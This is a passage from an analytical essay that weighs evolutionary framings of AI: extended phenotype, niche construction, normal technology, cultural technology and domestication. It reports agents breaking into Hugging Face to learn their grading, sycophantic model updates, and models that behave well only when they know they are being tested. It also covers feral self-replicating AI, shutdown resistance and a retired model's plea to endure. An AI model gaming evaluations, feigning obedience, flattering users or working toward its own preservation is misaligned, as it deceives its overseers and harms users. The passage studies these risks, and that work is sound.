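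Dawkins counts an artefact as part of an animal's extended phenotype only if differences in genes cause differences in the artefact, and those differences then affect how many copies of the same genes survive. A beaver's footprints in mud don't qualify, because their shape makes no difference to how many young the beaver raises.

Dawkins applied this test to human buildings in 2004, in *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended*, a reply to Kevin Laland, J. Scott Turner and Eva Jablonka. People often asked him whether a building was its architect's extended phenotype. He said no, because a building's success or failure does not change how common the architect's genes are. He allowed that his answer might be less firm if ideas could also count as replicators.

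AI fails the test for the same reason. Suppose an engineer has a gene variant that makes her slightly better at designing models, and one of her designs helps a hundred million people. Some of them may live longer or have more children, but they are no more likely than anyone else to carry her variant, so the design doesn't help it spread. Her salary might help her raise a larger family, but so would the same salary from a bank. If ideas count as replicators, AI could be the extended phenotype of a training method. AI would then be part of an evolving line of methods, which is closer to the lineages in the rival-population argument than to a human limb.

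In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, Dawkins imagines a research centre that opens in 2032, where geneticists study artefacts shaped by the genes of several animals at once, so the number of people who work on a model is not the problem. The museum displays human tools beside animal ones, but the geneticists work on things like silkworm cocoons and spider webs. Even chimpanzee toolmaking comes under memetics, the study of how ideas spread by copying.

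Other biologists use the term "extended phenotype" more broadly. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* defines it to include any change, intended or not, that an organism makes to its environment and that might affect its own reproduction. Baumard, André and colleagues (2023), in *The Gene's-Eye View of Culture*, argue that many human products are extended phenotypes, from make-up to political constitutions. No gene codes for the content of Harry Potter, but they argue that in animals with flexible minds, genes rarely specify the finished object. Male bowerbirds build decorated structures to attract females, and now decorate them with plastic chips, coins and rifle shells. The birds evolved a drive to impress females and a brain that can find ways to do it. In the same way, people evolved goals such as status, partners and a good reputation, and they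 invent ways to reach them.

Baumard and colleagues also consider two other objections, that culture builds up over generations and that many people with conflicting interests produce it together. They find simpler versions of both among bowerbirds and apes, so they see no need to treat culture as a separate set of replicators.

By this standard AI is an extended phenotype, since people build and use it for income, status and company. But so is almost everything else people make, and the label no longer implies that AI helps anyone reproduce. A bower covered in plastic still attracts a mate, whereas an AI companion might satisfy someone's desire for company without leading to any children. Evolved goals would explain the companion's popularity in either case. The label therefore fits AI only loosely. It would fit strictly if inherited differences between people led them to build different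 AI systems, and those systems then changed how common the underlying genes were. Baumard and colleagues expect people to give up a technology when they find a better one, so AI systems that kept spreading after their users wanted to drop them would count against the looser version.

### Niche construction and cultural inheritance

Biology has a closer match in niche construction, in which organisms change their environment, which changes how natural selection acts on them and other species. Laland and Sterelny (2006) use the example of a beaver dam. Standard theory explains the dam by how it helps the genes for building dams spread. But the dam also creates a pond, and living in a pond changes which teeth, tails and habits are useful. Later generations of beavers inherit the pond as well as the genes, and biologists call inheriting the pond ecological inheritance.

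Niche construction does not require genes for the activity itself. People learned dairy farming from their parents and neighbours through cultural inheritance, meaning teaching and imitation. The ability to digest milk as an adult then became common in herding societies. Mesoudi, Blanchet and colleagues (2013), in *Is Non-genetic Inheritance Just a Proximate Mechanism?*, argue that ecological and cultural inheritance are important enough to require changes to evolutionary theory. Jablonka had proposed, in *From replicators to heritably varying phenotypic traits* (2004), that biologists should start from heritable traits instead of genes, an approach that gives organisms a more active part in evolution. Biologists disagree about how much of the theory needs to change, but the extension model relies only on the uncontroversial point that people inherit tools and knowledge from earlier generations.

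AI fits this description well, whether or not it benefits anyone's genes. The next generation will inherit data centres and power lines much as young beavers inherit a pond, and will learn from other people how to train and use models.

AI could be entirely part of the human environment and still harm people, as air pollution does. Organisms can ruin their environments through niche construction, as cyanobacteria did when they made much of the early Earth uninhabitable for other microbes. The extension model rules out only the idea that AI is a second population that drives its own growth.

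The clearest evidence against this version would be AI that kept spreading and improving after people stopped maintaining it. A beaver dam, by contrast, eventually leaks and its pond drains once the beavers abandon it. AI spreading against people's wishes would not be enough, since traffic jams do that too.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They object that both hopeful and fearful forecasts tend to treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They present their alternative as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice to treat AI as a tool that people can and should control.

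Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that AI affects society through a long series of human decisions. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example for each stage: language models led to AI code editors, individuals used these to make simple apps, and the eventual result may be highly personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

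Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, therefore distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability at once, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users turned to one on a given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. But use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically. Product design was part of the obstacle, and a developer could remove that part in a day, but changing a hospital or a legal system takes longer. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite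 the enormous cost of not replacing it.

They also argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research, would produce better designs. But they think it would not lead to superintelligence, because the other obstacles to building and using powerful systems would remain.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability also bears on whether AI is like a second species, because they think this ability depends more on mastering tools, including AI, than on biology. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting events such as elections, especially when the forecasters work in teams with simple software. The writer Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so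 there is no reason to think they are near the limit of that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that his objection rests on the biological view of ability they reject. If human ability includes the use of tools, as Butler's comparison of machines to limbs also implied, then AI's abilities should be compared with those of people who also have AI, unless AI systems refuse to help them.

Their optimism about safety rests on control, which means limiting and monitoring what AI systems can do. In 2025 they thought control did not look particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthrough, even without alignment, which means giving a system the right goals. They expected controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

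AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that diffusion will be slow, that AI progress has speed limits, and that control is enough. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. That criticism seems right about competitive exclusion. In Hardin's bank, one depositor takes thousands of years to displace the other but still ends up with everything. Slow diffusion gives people valuable time to react, but it doesn't show where AI's growth comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point is that diffusion consists of people deciding to buy, permit and use AI. In the competition equations, that would mean humans supply much of AI's growth term.

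The two have become more explicit about when they might be wrong. In their 2025 guide, they conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI developers achieve recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, defended the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

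Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They acknowledge rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, but see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. This is evidence about the present pace of progress, and later agents may do better.

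Success at AI research would not by itself refute their view, since they say the important limits are elsewhere. It would count most against their view if AI systems increased their own computing power and influence without people's agreement at any stage. If AI clearly beat well-equipped human forecasters, that would refute one of their predictions, but it would show only that AI was better at forecasting.

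### AI as a cultural and social technology

In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that people should see large models as a way to use information that other people have accumulated, and not primarily as intelligent agents. They compare these models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, according to *‘Large A.I. Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies’*, a post that quotes the article.

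Print is a natural comparison for AI because it changed how knowledge passes between people, and markets are a less obvious one. The price of wheat summarises what thousands of farmers, millers and shippers know about supply and demand, and a baker can act on it without meeting any of them. Similarly, someone who asks a language model how to prune an apple tree gets a summary of what many gardeners have written. Like a library, the model may be more useful than any one of those gardeners without being a rival to them.

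This claim doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly. If every office adopted large models tomorrow, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would be wrong, but the models could still be a way of using human knowledge. *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes an August 2025 post in which Farrell acknowledged that models had improved since the *Science* article but stood by its argument.

In May 2026, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi developed the position in *AI as Social Technology*, arguing that it is a category error to regard large models as early versions of agents with motives of their own. They compare models to libraries and languages as cultural technologies, and to markets and bureaucracies as social technologies. They describe AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution, whose earlier shocks gave rise to the modern social sciences. They think AI may prove very important,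 but not in the ways that inherited myths about it suggest.

If they are right, competitive exclusion does not apply directly, because a market cannot exist without its buyers and sellers, but people can still suffer badly. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants exported grain from Ireland while people there starved, because the hungry could not pay for it. Explaining those deaths does not require treating the grain market as a rival species. Likewise, AI could direct income and land away from most people while remaining part of human society, and the competition would be between the people it enriched and everyone else.

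The comparison with libraries would be weaker if models learned mainly from their own experiments or from one another. Some game-playing programs learned this way years ago, by playing against themselves. A discovery that no person had made is also hard to describe as access to what others already know, although human scientists build on earlier work too. The claim about agency would be weaker if a system kept pursuing the same aim whatever its owners asked, because it would then look much less like a library or a market.

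### Agents that pursue goals nobody intended

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Critics of the extension model say such incidents show that AI has begun to pursue goals that nobody gave it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the incident as the rise and fall of "secret AI civilizations". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who objected to Patel's language but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers needed much better ways to test and contain them.

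One reply is that talk of rogue agents hides the people responsible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect its environment and managers' decisions may end up building the company's defence for it. That is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't settle whether AI is an extension of human society, because people can be liable for harm done by a separate being, as a dog's owner may be when the dog bites someone.

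Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and regard the incidents as mainly a failure of security. They say that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They think further investment in control is likely to achieve more than further investment in alignment. They also propose changing how companies are run so that staff use the available tools.

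Kapoor and Narayanan also admit to several mistakes. In their 2025 guide, they located the risks of AI in deployment, but these agents were still being evaluated. They now say they paid too little attention to dangers during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They once thought control did not look especially hard, but now call it an unsolved problem that needs continued research as agents improve. These are substantial changes to the part of their argument about people remaining in charge.

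They think the incidents support another part of their argument, the prediction that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it causes serious harm. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and the public learned what had happened and reacted fiercely. This is some evidence, but it comes only from cases that people noticed, which would exclude agents that hid their activity well. Many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly. If they do, these clumsy, visible incidents will be a poor guide to future behaviour.

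Farrell and Shalizi published their essay before the Hugging Face break-in, but their comparison with bureaucracies suggests a reply. A government department may spend what is left of its budget in March so that the treasury doesn't cut the next one, although no minister or voter wants this. An organisation can behave as if it had a goal that none of its members chose. The agents' interest in their grades may have a similar origin, since people had put them in a situation where grades mattered. But a bureaucracy works through officials, who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Agents can carry out the same steps without anyone who might object, so the comparison explains less as they do more of the work this way.

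Even so, having goals is different from having an independent source of growth. The competition equations have no term for goals, and *Paramecium* presumably has none. An agent might pursue an aim that everyone at its company opposed and still depend on that company for computers and electricity. Dogs also have goals, but people still largely decide which ones breed.

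## The case for treating AI as a domesticated population

Dogs evolved while people decided which of them would breed. Under the domesticated-population model, AI systems likewise form a Darwinian population but are not humanity's rivals, because people choose which systems to copy.

According to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, nineteenth-century acclimatisation societies, which introduced foreign plants and animals, already used control of reproduction as a test of domestication, and many modern definitions keep it. Domestication in this sense comes in degrees. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. *What do we owe feral animals?* defines feral animals as those that descend from domestic animals but live in the wild and reproduce without people's deliberate oversight or support. People sometimes reverse this change by taming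 feral horses, whose foals then grow up as ordinary domestic animals.

### Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the fullest case for this model in *The Selfish Machine?*. They agree with Hendrycks that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but they point out that the conditions are minimal and that populations meet them to very different degrees. They describe these differences using Darwinian spaces, an idea the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. Each dimension of such a space is a feature that makes evolution more or less like the textbook case, and every evolving population has a position in the space.

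Godfrey-Smith's dimensions include how faithfully parents pass on their traits and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. He also considers whether some parts of an organism specialise in reproduction, as eggs and sperm do, and how smooth the fitness landscape is. On a smooth landscape, a small change in an organism makes a small difference to its success, so a population can improve step by step. Rabbits are close to the textbook case on all of these dimensions. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but do not vary. Empires are also marginal because, although they grow at one another's expense, nobody can say exactly when one reproduces.

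AI development differs from the textbook case in several ways that Boudry and Friederich discuss:

| Feature | Textbook Darwinian population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely changes that engineers design |
| Inheritance | From parents only | Also from competitors, shared code and older systems |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a redesign from scratch |
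| What selects | An environment without foresight | People with purposes |

These differences do not all matter equally. Tangled inheritance, for example, is weaker evidence than it looks. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that bacteria often take genes from unrelated neighbours, yet bacteria still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important difference. People both design new variants and decide which ones to keep. Deciding which to keep has more effect on the outcome, because a selector with a purpose would determine which traits spread even if every variation were random. Their example is GPT-5, which OpenAI designed and decided to release. GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself with slight variations and competing against other language models in the wild.

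### Why foresight need not favour selfishness

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that AI evolves, but he bases his prediction that it will become selfish on animals that evolved without anyone choosing among them. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory but think the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

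Dogs are the main example in this argument. Breeders of many kinds of dog wanted meek, obedient animals, and people killed dogs that attacked humans or kept those dogs from breeding. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and it produced the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and got them. In the same way, an army that selected AI systems for lethality would get lethal systems, which would still be domesticated as long as the army controlled their copying. The model therefore implies that the way to predict AI's traits is to find out what the people selecting it want, but it does not imply that AI is safe.

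Boudry and Friederich argue that people's liking for floppy ears already explains why they breed cocker spaniels. One could still describe a domestic animal as selfish at the level of its genes, for example by saying that cocker spaniel genes manipulate people into breeding more of the dogs by giving the dogs floppy ears, but Boudry and Friederich call such talk misleading.

Hendrycks expects competition between companies to override what people want. Boudry and Friederich answer with two technologies that became safer under competition, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers care about it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although early critics predicted that rivalry between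 suppliers would weaken safety standards.

Boudry and Friederich also consider two ways AI differs from reactors and aircraft. Regulators can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but AI has too many uses for such a list. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with many uses will face many kinds of test, and that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding heredity, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

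The historical comparisons show that competition does not necessarily make a technology more dangerous. But an air crash is public, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the victims include the airline's own customers. Buyers have less reason to reject an AI system whose harm falls on strangers or takes years to appear. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that safety depends on regulation, liability and consumer preferences.

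Boudry and Friederich's largest concession concerns feral AI. They would expect AI systems to evolve a drive for dominance and to resist shutdown if the systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. But escape from human control need not lead to blind evolution, because sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own successors. That could also be disastrous for humans, so the argument rules out less than it may seem to. It addresses one route to dangerous AI, the gradual evolution of selfishness in a market, and deliberately leaves aside instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources.

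### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 PNAS published Boudry's letter *Domesticated, not feral*, a response to the April paper on evolvable AI. The letter condensed his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in the journal, and Boudry answered them in *What Does AI Want?*. Both sides believe uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and what today's systems already show.

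They differ first over who controls copying. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the trio say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central programme. Breeders with different tastes pull a species in different directions, which makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. This is a good answer to the claim that many selectors amount to blind selection. It is less reassuring about control, because a single careless breeder can keep a dangerous trait in circulation.

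The April paper also described some research systems as moving closer to an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the more successful versions produce further versions. Boudry points out that success depends mostly on two sets of programming problems that people chose, so humans still decide what counts as fit. He is less convincing when he answers the trio's worry that breeding for intelligence will erode human control. He cites chess programs, which now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves, while the intelligence that worries the trio includes skills such as persuasion and hacking, which an AI could use against human controls.

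Müller and colleagues grant that deception in AI may come from training rather than evolution, but they think it is dangerous either way. A system that can deceive people and act in the world gains leverage over them, and it could use that leverage to acquire the ability to replicate with variation, which would make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry answers with the biological meaning of deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else understands nothing, but its genes spread because the pattern fools predators. He argues that a language model's future copying does not depend on whether it fools anyone, so training produces only the appearance of deception, learned from human writing, much as a chatbot that declares its love gives only the appearance of romance. He adds that when companies find deceptive behaviour, they train against it, which is selection in the opposite direction.

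Part of this dispute is about a word. An operator who believes a model's false report is misled regardless of how the report arose, and the trio's argument requires only that the operator is misled. Boudry's stronger point is that there is no reason for deception to improve over generations unless successful deception makes a model more likely to be copied. Whether it does is a factual question, and the history of GPT-4o is relevant to it.

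The trio also argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which biologists call selecting on the phenotype. This makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses. Testers who run 10,000 trials have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If people use the model 100 million times a day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged by looks and behaviour, knowing nothing of genetics. That is true, but a dangerous puppy is only one dog, while all running copies of a model share the same weights and so may share the same hidden flaw.

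The case depends on whether AI has interests of its own. Boudry distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and serve self-preservation, from the narrow, temporary goals of software. He says that a language model nobody is using will "just sit there". Eric Drexler independently reached a similar view in *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026. Developers select parameters, designs and training methods for how well they perform tasks, not for the persistence of individual systems. Many AI products also combine dozens of models that run only for the length of a task, so it is unclear what would be preserving itself. Drexler accepts that models can imitate human ambition and fear of death, but thinks developers can change such learned patterns more easily than evolved drives.

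The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Boudry quotes, defends talk of AI motives as a way to predict what systems do. That seems right about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which pursued information about their grades through many steps, but it does not show that they wanted to survive. Still, Boudry's argument about idle models will become less relevant as people leave agents running for longer, since those agents will rarely be idle.

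The reply to Boudry begins with the precautionary principle that governments adopted at Rio in 1992, which says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The trio say that when the outcomes experts consider possible include the collapse of society, the only acceptable policy is to plan for the worst of them. Boudry objects that precaution can kill. He blames fear of nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and points out that Denmark and several other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots even though COVID caused far more of them. He accepts that risks of irreversible catastrophe may call for a special rule, but doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge whether a system has goals.

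Boudry and the trio also argued over the April paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, and that AI has no such history. The trio replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which such viruses reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

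In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He predicts that docile AI systems will hunt the feral ones in an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. In a footnote he admits that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but says that feral AI would have to face domesticated AI as well as humans. His prediction therefore depends on the domesticated systems being capable and loyal enough.

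Neither side says how to tell when a system is about to cross from one condition to the other. Rana and Singh addressed this question in a letter to the journal later in July. They cite Continual Harness, an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run, as a sign that the question is urgent. They want developers of powerful agents to record the lineage of prompts, memories, adapters and merged models, much as breeders keep pedigrees. Under their proposal, a developer could release a system only if it did not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, people could revoke each variant, and it had passed shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Most of these requirements are yes-or-no, which makes them easy to audit, but Rana and Singh don't say how much variation or persistence would be too much in a system that meets them all.

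### GPT-4o and its users

GPT-4o is the best-known case of a model whose traits affected its survival. OpenAI released it in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original.

Users were already shaping the model before its retirement became an issue. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The small group of users who tried the update before its release liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Managers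 sided with the users and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days later.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the #Keep4o protest that followed. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for things like creative work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what most users thought. But within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

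GPT-4o did not stay for long. In September OpenAI confirmed that it might switch emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In November, according to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it "dies soon". Announcing the final retirement in January, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. The company also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model. OpenAI removed it from ordinary use in ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Some business customers kept it until 3 April, and developers could still use it through the company's API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

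One could describe this as selection for appeal to humans. GPT-4o's manner made some people so fond of it that they protested when OpenAI tried to remove it, and their protest helped keep it in ChatGPT for about six more months. Later models even inherited some of this appeal, in a sense, because OpenAI says the protesters' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it gave more personality and adjustable warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem.

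But this was also breeding. OpenAI chose to restore the model, chose which of its traits to reproduce, and retired it when few people were using it. The protesters could not copy its weights. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model, but without the weights they could only imitate its manner. Both descriptions can be true, because appeal to humans is one of the traits breeders select for, as the cocker spaniel shows. OpenAI kept the warmth and rejected the extreme flattery, as a competent breeder would, although it noticed the difference only after release.

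The GPT-4o case shows that users' feelings about a model can affect how long it lasts and what its successors are like. The effect was weak, since it only delayed one retirement and influenced two successors, and there is no sign that GPT-4o set out to save itself. The case does not refute Boudry's claim that fooling people does not help a model to be copied, because GPT-4o's supporters valued its warmth. But a model that gained people's affection by misleading them could benefit in the same way.

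Anthropic's treatment of an older model, Claude Opus 3, suggests another way that models could come to be preserved. The company retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, partly because many people loved its character. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic also reports interviewing the model about its retirement. The model said it hoped its "spark" would endure in future models and asked for somewhere to publish its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company has not promised to do the same for every model, because the cost of serving old models rises with their number. If developers started keeping models because of what the models said, a lineage that argued well for its own preservation could outlast an indifferent one, whether or not either wanted anything.

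Traits can also spread between models without any developer deciding to copy them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing entered later training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Developers usually modify their commercial models to prevent this, and people still control which models to run.

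### Rival firms as breeders

A dog breeder chooses the parents and lives with the puppies, but for AI these roles belong to different people. Staff set the training objective, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies as the source of the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Managers decide what to release, customers decide what to use, and competitors imitate what sells. In April 2025 the result was a sycophantic OpenAI model, even though the company's published guidelines explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

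Darwin described unconscious selection as a process between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which people keep the animals they prefer and gradually change the breed without meaning to. The market for AI often resembles this more than deliberate breeding. Suppose two companies sell similar assistants, but one assistant flatters its users and its customer base grows 2 percent a month faster as a result. After three years, that customer base will have doubled relative to its rival's, even if the managers of both companies and most of their customers would have preferred honesty.

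Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested language models optimised to win over audiences, for example in sales and on social media. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric. Drexler also thinks the main danger is AI that becomes extremely good at pleasing people in ways that damage their judgement and independence.

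Müller and colleagues argue that selfish traits could return even if developers select for docility, because online platforms may select for the ability to capture attention and criminals for hacking ability. They ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry answers that tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive for profit, and that blaming the tobacco plant would explain nothing. His account fits the present situation better, because it identifies people who could act differently and whom a government could regulate. But it is less reassuring than the word "domesticated" suggests, because most people affected by AI do not choose its traits, just as smokers did not breed the tobacco.

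### Docility and the appearance of docility

Boudry cites newer models' better scores on alignment tests as some of the evidence that domestication is working. However, these tests measure how a model behaves while it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a system might understand which traits people are selecting for and fake them. They reply that this objection assumes the system is already selfish without explaining how it became so. They add that for this pretence to evolve, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last while the designers failed to respond.

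The first reply is hard to reconcile with Boudry's later essays, where he says that models produce deceptive text because they learned from people, "with all our foibles and inner demons". If he is right, training could produce the first models that behave well only when observed, and selection could then act on them.

The second reply is stronger. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 900 are obedient, 90 are openly disobedient and 10 are pretenders that obey only during tests. A perfect test of behaviour removes the 90 and passes the other 910. The pretenders' share rises only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, and repeating the test would not raise it further. Pretenders become common only if they have some other advantage. If each left 10 percent more descendants than an obedient model, perhaps because it cut corners when nobody was watching, pretenders would be in the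 majority after 48 generations. That would take decades for large models, which developers replace perhaps once or twice a year, but much less time for prompts and stored memories, which change more often. The test itself can also give pretenders an advantage if obedient models sometimes fail it by accident, while pretenders recognise it and always pass.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) studies this problem in whole populations. Each simulated model has a set of beliefs that affect both its score on alignment tests and its real value, and the scores influence which models contribute to the next generation. The simulation can vary how closely scores match real value and estimate how often testing selects a harmful model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related formal result, that good behaviour which evolved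 under a penalty may not last once the penalty is gone.

Real models sometimes recognise tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, in which models often referred to the evaluation in their written reasoning. When the researchers removed this awareness, the models misbehaved more, so some of their good behaviour had depended on knowing they were being tested. But the paper's thesis is that models may also act out the misalignment that researchers seem to be looking for. This partly supports Boudry's view of deception, and it means that a poor test can make a model look either better or worse behaved than it is. Developers can also run experiments that change a model's internal activity, and not just its instructions. Dog breeders never had such a check, though it works only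 for traits that developers already know how to find inside the model.

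## Humans and AI as parts of one evolving unit

Cattle and their breeders depend on each other but reproduce separately. In a few cases in the history of life, two partners came to reproduce as one. If that happened to humans and AI, natural selection would act on the two together, and which one was in charge would matter more than which could displace the other. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that such a merger would need surprisingly little. He has since revised the argument twice.

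### How two lineages become one

In a transition in individuality, things that once reproduced separately become parts of a composite individual, which reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. The best-known example is the complex cell, which makes up animals, plants and fungi. According to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*, it began 1.8 to 2 billion years ago, when a microbe called an archaeon engulfed a bacterium and did not digest it. The two then reproduced together, so each came to depend on the other's success. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Over time they lost most of their genes or passed them to the host. Human mitochondrial DNA now encodes only 13 proteins, and mitochondria cannot live outside the cell.

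Some evolutionary transitions unite relatives, as when single cells formed the first multicellular bodies. Biologists call transitions that unite unrelated partners "egalitarian", although the partners may end up very unequal.

Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, count the transition from cooperating partners to a composite individual as complete only when the partners work as one body and form a single line of descent. The Hawaiian bobtail squid and its luminous bacteria help each other, but both can live alone, and each new squid has to find its own bacteria. Pea aphids pass their *Buchnera* bacteria directly to their young, so the family trees of the two species match.

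The origin of such joint reproduction is hard to explain. Selection can improve partnerships only if they already reproduce and their offspring resemble them, so selection cannot have created those abilities. Rainey proposes that something outside the partners can supply them at first, a process he calls scaffolding.

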